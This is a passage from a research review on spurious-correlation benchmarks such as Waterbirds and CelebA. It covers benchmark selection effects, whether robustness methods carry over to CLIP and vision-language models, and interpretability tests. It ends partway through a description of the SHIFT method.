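The datasets a field settles on affect which methods look good. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed this in *The Benchmark Lottery* using SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. They ranked about 55 models by their average score on every possible subset of the tasks. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three.

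Another of their examples is Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score was not the best on any single task, and leaving out one task could change the winner. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found the same sensitivity in comparisons of newer language models when it varied the mix of subjects in sets of 1,000 questions.

Group DRO's average lead in its original results also depends on which datasets are included. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three datasets, and its worst-group accuracy was on average 7.3 points higher than that of balanced sampling. Without MultiNLI, the average lead would have been 4.5 points.

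Dehghani and colleagues argue that the research community then makes such choices permanent. Reviewers commonly complain that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset", so authors learn to include the expected ones. The researchers checked papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which favors models that process both together.

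Waterbirds and CelebA probably both favor methods that reweight known groups, because each dataset has one misleading feature with two values, and the validation data identify it. A method that can find misleading features nobody has thought of scores no higher for it.

Repeatedly using the same test set is another risk. Researchers build on methods that scored well, so in theory scores can rise without real improvement once the number of models tried far exceeds the number of test examples. Studies of popular datasets and online competitions have found little of this, and having many classes makes it less likely. The risk is higher for CelebA, which has only two classes and a score that depends on 180 photographs of blond men. That justifies checking for the problem but doesn't show that it has occurred.

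### What made these datasets convenient

Training on Waterbirds takes very little compute. Even 300 passes through its training images take less compute than nine passes through CelebA. This makes thorough comparisons possible, such as the one by Idrissi's team, which took 7,000 training runs.

Sagawa and colleagues also released the datasets, their training code, and scripts for changing the backgrounds, group sizes or spurious feature. Researchers with a new idea could start from a working experiment, as Bell and colleagues did for Citybirds.

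Researchers could also copy earlier scores from published tables, even though tuning differed between papers. A new dataset has no such tables, so its first users have to run every competing method themselves.

Finally, researchers knew the spurious feature in these datasets in advance, so they could tell at once whether a method had helped. With hospital data, they would first have to find out which spurious features the model relied on.

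Nobody seems to have surveyed robustness researchers about their choice of datasets, so how much each of these advantages contributed can only be inferred. The effect of reviewers' demands is the hardest to assess, because Dehghani and colleagues describe those demands from experience of the field in general, and researchers may include Waterbirds before a reviewer asks for it.

### The link with AI safety

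Distribution shift also interested people who worried about AI accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed it as one of five research problems. In one example, a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors also uses them in an office. They wanted models to perform well often in new conditions and to detect when they were performing badly, so that they could act cautiously or ask a person. They proposed training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence remained accurate on noisy or accented speech. They also called for stress tests on data substantially different from the training data.

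Waterbirds tests only a small part of robustness. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure whether a model flags the answers it is unsure of, and every combination of bird and background in the test set also appears in the training set.

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) records a grant of $1,337,600 over four years for Liang, a computer scientist, and about three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global catastrophic risks, wanted to train younger researchers and help establish the field as well as solve technical problems. Liang's initial topics included resistance to adversarial attacks and models that can estimate their own uncertainty. They did not include spurious correlations, but the funder deliberately left the agenda open.

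Sagawa and colleagues, with Liang as last author, introduced Waterbirds in a 2019 paper and acknowledged funding from "an Open Philanthropy Project Award." This is very likely the same grant, since the recipient and dates match. Toyota Research Institute also contributed, and two of the authors held fellowships from Stanford and Facebook. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1.5 million over three years for Liang's research.

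Safety funding therefore helped create Waterbirds. There is much less reason to think it made the dataset popular, because Waterbirds was inexpensive to use and had ready baselines, which would have attracted other researchers regardless of who funded it. Research on distribution shift and research on AI safety have remained somewhat separate, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) was still working out which causes of distribution shift correspond to which safety problems.

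### Datasets as laboratory organisms

The best defense of Waterbirds is that it is useful in the same way as the fruit fly. Geneticists have studied fruit flies for more than a century because the flies breed quickly, cost little, and let researchers alter one gene and see what changes. Few people need a classifier for birds pasted onto backgrounds, but with these images an experimenter knows what causes the classifier to fail, can change that cause, and can repeat the test cheaply.

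Such experiments have produced real knowledge. For example, Kirichenko's team found that ordinary networks already learn good features for recognizing birds, and Kamath's team explained the flaw in IRM's penalty. Zech's team worked with real X-rays and could change how many pneumonia patients came from each hospital, but they could not produce the X-ray that the same patient would have had at the other hospital.

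Sharing one dataset also lets laboratories build on and correct each other's work, and a cheap one lets more of them take part. Defenders can also point to the history of benchmarks. Statisticians had warned against reusing public test sets, yet *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson credits ImageNet with overcoming a stigma around deep learning, because doubters needed striking results on a test they understood. He hopes for more academic benchmarking, but on new benchmarks. ImageNet's success offers only limited support for using Waterbirds, though, because ImageNet had more than a million real photographs.

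This defense supports using the datasets for experiments better than it supports using them to rank methods. Studies of flies are informative about people because the two share many genes. Research on Waterbirds and research on a set of X-rays share little except the type of network and how researchers train it, so a finding about training is more likely to carry over than one method's two-point lead. *Position* (2026) likewise recommends experiments that test a particular idea over marginal gains on a leaderboard.

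Using small datasets is defensible only if researchers also check their results on realistic data, just as a drug tested on flies must still be tested in people. Early AI researchers often skipped this check. The language researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called their belief that toy problems would lead to general intelligence "the fallacy of the first step".

Realistic data must also contain the problem being studied. Bell and colleagues tried their procedure for choosing a method on Dollar Street, a dataset of household object photographs. But by their own measure, $K$, spurious correlations are not a main source of difficulty in that dataset, so good results on it would be weak evidence that a method resists them.

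CheXpert, the set of real chest X-rays, is a better check because its $K$ is almost the same as that of the two bird datasets. On CheXpert, the method that did best on the closest bird dataset scored within about a point of the best method. Scores on CheXpert vary widely between methods, so this gives the defense some support. But it is a single case, and sampling the groups equally, which can be chosen without any bird results, did slightly better.

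## Large pretrained models: whether the gains carry over

Most of the image networks discussed so far started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on the benchmark itself. Developers now often start from models pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and may use them without further training. There are three separate questions about these models: whether they do well on the small benchmarks, whether the special training methods still help them, and whether a method's rank on the benchmarks predicts how well it handles naturally occurring spurious correlations. If a model scored 97% on Waterbirds because it had seen many birds in pretraining, that would answer only the first question.

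### Waterbirds without any training

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, combines an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a user compares it with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no examples of the task. Newer vision-language models connect an image network to a language model and answer questions about a picture.

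A zero-shot model never sees the Waterbirds training images, so any reliance on the background must come from its pretraining. In the table, the CLIP accuracies come from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). The rest come from Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, who told three vision-language models which species count as waterbirds and asked whether each picture showed one. All figures are percentages:

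| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.1 | 90.5 | 70.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen | 96.0 | 64.0 | 81.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama | 70.9 | 39.0 | 79.9 | 94.3 |
| LLaVA | 99.8 | 77.4 | 13.2 | 59.3 |

Every model does worse on both kinds of bird when the background doesn't match. Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of this drop, because it also depends on how readily a model answers "yes". LLaVA misses two fifths of the waterbirds even on water, while Llama mistakes 29% of the landbirds on land for waterbirds. Comparing each model's accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds is more informative. Qwen's accuracy falls by 13 points on waterbirds when the background is land, and by 32 points on landbirds when it is water. Llama's drops are almost the same (14 and 32 points), although its worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower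 than Qwen's.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) compared zero-shot models with networks trained on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model that reasons before it answers, reached 70.6% accuracy on the worst group. A much smaller network reached 74.9% when trained with ERM, 82.2% with group DRO and 90.7% with DFR, which retrains only the last layer. CLIP scored 31.5%, even though this version was larger and had been trained on about two billion images.

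The wording of the classes probably explains much of CLIP's low score. Roder and Schweighofer compared each image with the class names, and the word "waterbird" contains the name of the spurious feature, so CLIP could easily match it to any bird near water. On Spawrious, where the classes are dog breeds, the same CLIP model scored between 79.6% and 92.4% on the worst group across all six versions. On the hardest many-to-many version it scored 79.9%, compared with 66.7% for the best trained method. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog photographs on the web, where breeds have no strong link to these backgrounds. Qwen3-VL's score also depends on wording. They told it to ignore the background, and it did much worse without that instruction.

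On CelebA, Qwen2-VL recognized 96.6% of the blond men, the group on which ERM networks usually fail. But it correctly classified only 74.8% of the non-blond women and 81.7% of the non-blond men. Weighted by group size in CelebA, its average accuracy was 81%, below the 85% a model would get by always answering "not blond". Fewer than half of the people it classified as blond have that label. Hosseini and colleagues found that hair color is ambiguous even to people in many of the disputed pictures, so Qwen2-VL may have a different threshold for "blond" than CelebA's annotators.

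### Odd pictures and familiar photographs

Hosseini and colleagues doubt that Waterbirds is a good test for large pretrained models. A model may fail on a bird pasted onto a forest because the picture looks artificial. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but a weaker reason to distrust the gaps between backgrounds, because every Waterbirds image is a composite, including those of waterbirds on water. If pasting alone confused the models, it should hurt all four combinations of bird type and background. Hosseini and colleagues still interpret the gaps as a clear sign that the models rely on spurious correlations.

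Another worry is that the models have seen the source photographs, which come from public collections. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that CLIP's training data include earlier robustness benchmarks. A model that remembers a bird from its original photograph should recognize it more easily on any background. That would make the scores too high and the gaps too small, so it can't explain the gaps.

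Three species in Waterbirds are mislabeled, which matters more for zero-shot models than for models trained on the dataset, because zero-shot models can't learn the wrong labels from the training set. A zero-shot model that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93.5% on the two waterbird groups. Qwen and Llama already score about that on waterbirds in front of water.

### Misleading cues in ordinary photographs

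To avoid pasted images, Hosseini and colleagues built SpurLens, a program that looks for spurious cues in existing photographs. For each kind of object, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear near the object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 remove unsuitable proposals, such as parts of the object itself.
2. An object detector scores every photograph for each remaining cue.
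3. The vision-language model says whether it sees the object in the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores for a cue, and in equally many with the lowest.
4. The program keeps the cue with the largest difference in accuracy.

It repeats the search on photographs without the object, where "yes" is a hallucination. The table gives the averages for COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, in percent:

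| Model | Sees a real object, cue present | Sees a real object, cue absent | Sees a missing object, cue present | Sees a missing object, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

All five models had gaps of both kinds. LLaVA, for example, often reported a bird when the picture showed only a bird feeder.

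The reported gaps are somewhat exaggerated, because they are the largest of many and were measured on the same photographs used to select them. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 50 photographs has a standard error of about 6 points, so the largest of many such differences will be well above zero even if no cue has any effect. Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps are statistically significant when compared with a random baseline, so the gaps are probably real but smaller than in the table.

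Photographs without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller object. To avoid this problem, the team deleted the parts of the image that contain the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The outline of the deleted area may reveal some objects, but that should happen with or without the cue.

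Instructions that warned the models about misleading backgrounds, or named the strongest cue, left the gaps about as large as before. A simple classifier trained on the image network's features had a gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same kind of test. This suggests that much of the problem arises before the language model is involved.

None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B, came out in February and had the smallest recognition gap on COCO, but Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to compare models.

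### Better features or a better last layer

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether special training methods give a network better features or only a better last layer. They trained networks with several methods, then retrained each network's last layer with DFR on the same balanced data, so any remaining difference had to come from the features.

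On Waterbirds, ERM started at 68.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO at 90.6%. After DFR retrained their last layers, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO scored 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images, chest X-rays and two text datasets, no method's features beat ERM's by more than 1 to 2 points. DFR also could not improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layers were already close to optimal.

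The starting network mattered much more. On the satellite images, worst-region accuracy after DFR was 28% for a network that started from random weights and 44% for one pretrained on ImageNet. ConvNext Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with only ERM and a new last layer.

The Waterbirds record of 97.2% is higher than a network could score by recognizing every bird correctly, because some landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds. To reach it, ConvNext must have classified more than half of the mislabeled towhees, meadowlarks and wood pewees as waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude, for a different reason, that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. A ConvNext whose features had never been trained on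 Waterbirds reached 94.0% after DFR, and training on Waterbirds raised that only to 94.3%. The larger ImageNet has many of the same birds as classes.

Special methods are still necessary despite these results. Without DFR, many of the pretrained networks stayed near 20% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and none exceeded 51% on the worst group of CelebA. Larger networks and better pretraining supplied the features, but ordinary training still weighted them wrongly.

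However, DFR often failed to improve networks on the chest X-rays, where they can use a chest drain as a cue for a collapsed lung. A network's average accuracy predicted its worst-group accuracy after DFR almost perfectly on Waterbirds and CelebA, with an $r^2$ of about 1.0, but the $r^2$ on the X-rays was 0.2. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the X-ray networks had already learned to weight their features correctly.

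Special methods can also fail when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Roder and Schweighofer removed all landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set. ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, group DRO from 82.2% to 27.6% and DFR from 90.7% to 15.1%. Their own method, AutoBackSwap, reached 92.2%. It learns to separate birds from backgrounds and combines them in new ways. For this, one person spent just over four hours marking the birds in 287 images. Qwen3-VL's zero-shot 70.6% would also beat group DRO and DFR here, so a developer who has no exceptions to train on may do better with a large general model than with methods that need them.

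### Language models after pretraining

For text, Izmailov and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, and again found that special methods hardly improved the features. No published test seems to compare ERM, group DRO and DFR on a current large language model. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to how much such a comparison could show.

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmark scores after pretraining predict scores after instruction fine-tuning. They pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and other sources, fine-tuned them on the same data, and, for each of 20 benchmarks, correlated the scores before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with a billion. On MultiNLI, one of the standard tests for group DRO, it was −0.34 for the smaller models,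 so the mixtures that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse afterwards. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but it is still a reason to measure a method's benefit after the last stage of training.

Prompt wording can also change a language model's score. In *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote instructions about tone, ritual or persona that had nothing to do with the task, and a filter rejected any that used words from the subject. The team kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. With Qwen3.5-27B, the selected prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine and reasoning. Prompts from an optimizer that knew the task averaged 68.0%, and the best general-purpose prompt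 averaged 60.1%.

On one set of difficult science questions, prompts made mostly of meaningless characters scored 55.2%, about the same as the 54.4% for readable ones. Other irrelevant prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose the first answer 99.7% of the time. The gains did not extend to the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, which did slightly better with a standard request to reason step by step.

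Some of these effects may come from the answer format. A prompt that the search found for OLMo-3-7B on medical questions lowered that model's accuracy on school mathematics from 89.7% to 14.2%, and another model scored 0.1% with the same prompt. The prompt may have led the models to answer with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test, when the task called for a number.

If an irrelevant instruction can raise a score by several points, a robustness method's 2-point gain under a single prompt may not be a real improvement. These instructions are not spurious correlations in the usual sense, because nobody has shown that the irrelevant words predict the right answers in the training data.

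### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better under distribution shift too, so a higher score under shift doesn't show that a method made the model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate the two. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be model $f$'s accuracy on ordinary test data and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy under the shift. They fit a curve $\beta$ to standard models, which gives the usual accuracy under shift for each level of ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of $f$ is

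$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% under shift, and a second scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 68% under shift, and those with 90% usually get 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points. The second model is slightly more accurate under shift than the first, but less accurate than standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually are.

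A model can have high effective robustness and still be too inaccurate to be useful. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighboring video frames, but the training also lowered their accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a method raise both effective robustness and accuracy under shift.

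"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on artificial shifts, such as added noise, and on natural ones, such as a new test set collected by the same recipe as ImageNet. It compared the models by effective robustness, the accuracy a model keeps under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new test set. For images altered to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Most robustness methods gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more varied data, and even that gave small and uneven gains. On the new test set, a network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points where its ordinary accuracy predicted a loss of 8.6, an effective robustness of 1.1 points.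 Another network trained on the same 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that success on artificial images will transfer, but it doesn't test the methods from Waterbirds. Taori and colleagues wanted to include distributionally robust optimization, the family group DRO belongs to, but knew of no ImageNet models trained with it.

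### CLIP's gains and their cause

CLIP does much better than ImageNet-trained models on variants of ImageNet made to test robustness, but its advantage is uneven. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) sorted test images by what makes them unusual and found CLIP more robust than other models on six of ten factors, including color, texture and shape. It was less robust on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds, the factor that Waterbirds tests. According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP resists spurious correlations better than simple classifiers do, but has more trouble with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text that appears in the picture.

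CLIP differs from ImageNet models in its data and in its training objective, which matches images with captions. Several results suggest that its robustness comes from the data. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on data with an artificial spurious feature, the caption-matching objective made models no more robust than ordinary supervised training. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that models trained without CLIP's objective also tend to rely less on spurious features when they are pretrained on larger datasets. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), CLIP's effective robustness dropped sharply after researchers trained a new last layer on ImageNet and left the image network unchanged. Training only the last layer seems to be enough to make a model rely on ImageNet's misleading patterns again.

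Training data could explain CLIP's apparent robustness in two ways. Varied images may teach the model better features, or the training set may include images from the ImageNet variants used to test it. If it does include them, part of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from familiarity with the test images.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues also suspected that the ImageNet variants make CLIP look more robust than it is, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they built CounterAnimal around the weaknesses of CLIP. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations, removed the poor ones and labeled the backgrounds by hand. Then they ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs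 with the background on which CLIP was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group. CounterAnimal covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The model the team used recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 30 points lower on the hard groups than on the easy ones. The team had chosen the groups by this model's errors, so its accuracy was certain to drop. But the other 20 CLIP models they tested, including some trained on different data, also lost between 9 and 24 points. ImageNet models had smaller drops.

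Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP does not always generalize better than ImageNet models. They are right that the ranking depends on the test, but CounterAnimal can't show which kind of model is more robust overall. The team kept an animal and a pair of backgrounds only if a CLIP model's accuracy differed between the two backgrounds, so the comparison favors ImageNet models for the same reason that older tests favor CLIP. Taori and colleagues had described a similar case in ImageNet-A, which contains only images that one network had misclassified. Slightly better networks improved on it very quickly.

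Wang and colleagues also report that larger CLIP models and better-filtered training data reduce the drop, while more data alone does not. Their figures (accuracy in percent) suggest that these gains largely follow general accuracy:

| CLIP model (B is the smallest size here, H the largest) | Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp (filtered) | 80.4 | 64.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 |
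| ViT-B/16 | DFN (filtered) | 85.0 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 |

CLIP models with similar accuracy on easy photographs have similar accuracy on hard ones, whatever their size or training data. Larger models and filtered data raise accuracy on both. The models differ much less in effective robustness, measured relative to other CLIP models, than their drops in accuracy on hard photographs alone suggest.

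Researchers also disagree about whether backgrounds cause the drops. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain the drops for CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes them more to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species, such as jaguars and cheetahs. Some of CounterAnimal's pairs make this plausible. The easy vulture photos show birds in the sky and the hard ones show birds in trees, so the birds are mostly flying in one group and perched in the other. The easy dung beetles are on the ground, and the hard ones are on a person's hand. Natural photographs are more realistic than Waterbirds images, but they make it harder to tell what caused a drop. In Waterbirds, an experimenter can put the same bird on both backgrounds.

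### No direct test of transfer

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a method's rank on Waterbirds or CelebA predicts how much it helps large pretrained models. To test this, researchers would apply many methods to the same pretrained model, rank them on the small benchmarks, and compare that ranking with the methods' effective robustness to spurious correlations that nobody had built into the data.

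Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to an ImageNet network and reduced its reliance on backgrounds with little loss of accuracy on the original images, so one method from the small benchmarks works at a larger scale. But they measured the improvement on ImageNet-9, which swaps backgrounds as Waterbirds does, and results for a single method can't show whether the rankings of methods carry over. Izmailov and colleagues tested DFR on X-rays, where the spurious feature occurs naturally, and did not find the large gains seen on Waterbirds.

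Roder and Schweighofer compared methods across several datasets, though all of them are artificial. Spurious Vehicles, which they created, shows four types of vehicle in four settings. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent, using networks pretrained on ImageNet:

| Method | Waterbirds | Spawrious, hard many-to-many | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 49.8 | 4.7 |
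| Group DRO | 82.2 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 39.1 | 9.2 |
| Training on edited images, with exact object outlines | 85.7 | 66.7 | 87.5 |

The first four methods rank in reverse order on Spawrious compared with Waterbirds. DFR and group DRO gain on Waterbirds by giving more weight to rare images that break the correlation, and the other two training sets have no such images. The method in the last row learns from the outlines which part of the picture matters, and it improved on ERM on all three datasets. A developer choosing a method would therefore learn more from checking whether the training data contain exceptions to the correlation than from the Waterbirds ranking.

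## Interpretability methods tested on the same datasets

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained model reaches its answers, for instance which parts of a picture it uses or what its internal numbers represent. These explanations are hard to check because, for most models, nobody knows the true one. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, makes them easier to check. Researchers know that ordinary networks trained on it rely on the background, they know which pixels are background, and they can measure how accuracy changes when that reliance falls.

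### Heat maps and masks

A heat map marks the regions of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, scored heat maps on Waterbirds by how much of the heat falls on the bird. If $A_p$ is the heat at pixel $p$, the score is

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{bird}} A_p}{\sum_{p} A_p}.$$

(EPG stands for Energy Pointing Game.) AIM itself is a change to the network that is meant to keep it focused on the bird, using only the class labels:

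1. An ordinary image network computes features on several grids laid over the picture, some fine and some coarse.
2. For each of the last two or three grids, a small extra network decides which locations to keep and sets the features at all others to zero.
3. The program adds up the remaining features, and a classifier predicts the label from the result.
4. Training lowers the classification error. On Waterbirds it also gradually reduces the share of locations kept, for example to 25%.

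Alshami and colleagues expected that a network forced to choose a few locations would choose the ones that generalize best. They tested this on standard Waterbirds and on a version in which every training background matches the bird. These are their results for ConvNeXt-tiny, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, in percent:

| Network | Standard, worst group | Standard, EPG | All backgrounds match, worst group | All backgrounds match, EPG |
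|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIM | 81.6 | 68.3 | 39.6 | 57.2 |
| AIM, two grids, 25% kept | 92.7 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| AIM, two grids, 35% kept | 92.3 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
| AIM, three grids, 25% kept | 91.2 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| AIM, three grids, 35% kept | 90.7 | 63.0 | 77.1 | 57.2 |

The accuracy gains are large, especially when the training set has no images with mismatched backgrounds, since group DRO and DFR need such images to learn from. But the gains depend on the network. With the older ResNet-50, AIM raised worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds from 71.1% to at most 77.3%. Group DRO reaches 91.4% with the same network, but it needs group labels.

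The heat maps are a poor guide to these gains. In the last row, accuracy on standard Waterbirds is 9 points higher than without AIM, but the share of heat on the bird is 5 points lower. In another experiment, Alshami and colleagues raised the share of locations kept in the three-grid version from 10% to 40%. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 90.7%, while the EPG score fell from 84.3% to 41.7%. The network without AIM had a higher EPG score (63.5%) than the 40% version but much lower worst-group accuracy (79.6%). Some of the variation in EPG is probably mechanical, since a network that keeps only 10% of the locations has few places for the heat to fall.

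The team also ran a user study in which 107 people compared pairs of heat maps and picked the one that focused better on the main object. They preferred AIM's map in 70.7% of cases. The study measured much the same thing as EPG, because both compare the map with what the network *should* use. If a network relied on water, an accurate map would therefore score worse than one from a faulty method that always highlighted the object.

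Alshami and colleagues' claim that the masks directly show the network's reasons ("what you see causes what you get") is only partly true. The main network processes the whole picture before the masks are applied, so the features at a location on the bird can contain information about the water around it. Pasting the same bird onto a new background and counting how many answers change, as Alavi did, would be a better test of whether the background still matters.

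### Removing the location heads from CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, tested their explanation by acting on it. CLIP's image network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which collect information from different parts of the picture. The final list of numbers for an image $I$ is a sum that includes a direct contribution $c_{l,h}$ from each head $h$ in each layer $l$:

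$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(I) + \text{other terms}.$$

Only the last four attention layers had much direct effect on CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, so the team studied the heads in those layers, 64 of them in the middle-sized model. Because CLIP represents images and sentences in the same space, sentences can describe what a head contributes. The labeling procedure works as follows:

1. Collect a head's contributions for many images.
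2. From 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT, pick the one along whose direction the contributions vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat until the head has, for example, 60 descriptions.

Some heads turned out to have a clear theme. One head's top descriptions were an arch, a triangle and an oval. Another's were photographs taken in Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. For Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked by hand every head concerned with location, and replaced its contribution with its average over many images. They did no further training. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads, tried this five times and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

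| Change to CLIP | ViT-B/16 (smallest) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads removed, best of five | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

If the labels were correct, removing the location heads would reduce errors caused by the background. In all three models, removing those heads worked better than removing random ones. This is better evidence than a heat map because the prediction could have failed.

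Removing heads at random also raises worst-group accuracy. This baseline accounts for more than half of the gain in the smallest model and 10 of the 25 points in ViT-L/14. Random heads have no special connection with backgrounds, so a more likely explanation is that removing them shifted CLIP's predictions toward "waterbird" or "landbird", which alone can raise worst-group accuracy. The CLIP version and the wording of the classes matter at least as much, since published worst-group accuracies for unmodified CLIP models on Waterbirds range from about 31% to 70%. The largest model also stayed below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

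Gandelsman and colleagues also note that many heads have no clear role and that their study covered only direct contributions. A head can pass information about the background to later heads, and removing its direct contribution doesn't prevent this.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it reads. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list as a combination of features. There are many more features than numbers in the list, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept.

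Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. From activations $x$, the autoencoder computes feature strengths $h$ and then an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. Neither term measures whether the features are meaningful, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with features that no person would recognize. Researchers therefore need another way to judge the features.

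### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea behind Waterbirds to text. A simple classifier learns to recognize professions from a language model's activations. The training texts pair each profession with one gender (every doctor is a man, for example), so the classifier learns gender along with profession. A person then reads descriptions of the autoencoder features the classifier relies on, picks out those about gender and sets them to zero. If the features separate the two concepts well, the classifier should become more accurate on texts where gender and profession are unrelated.

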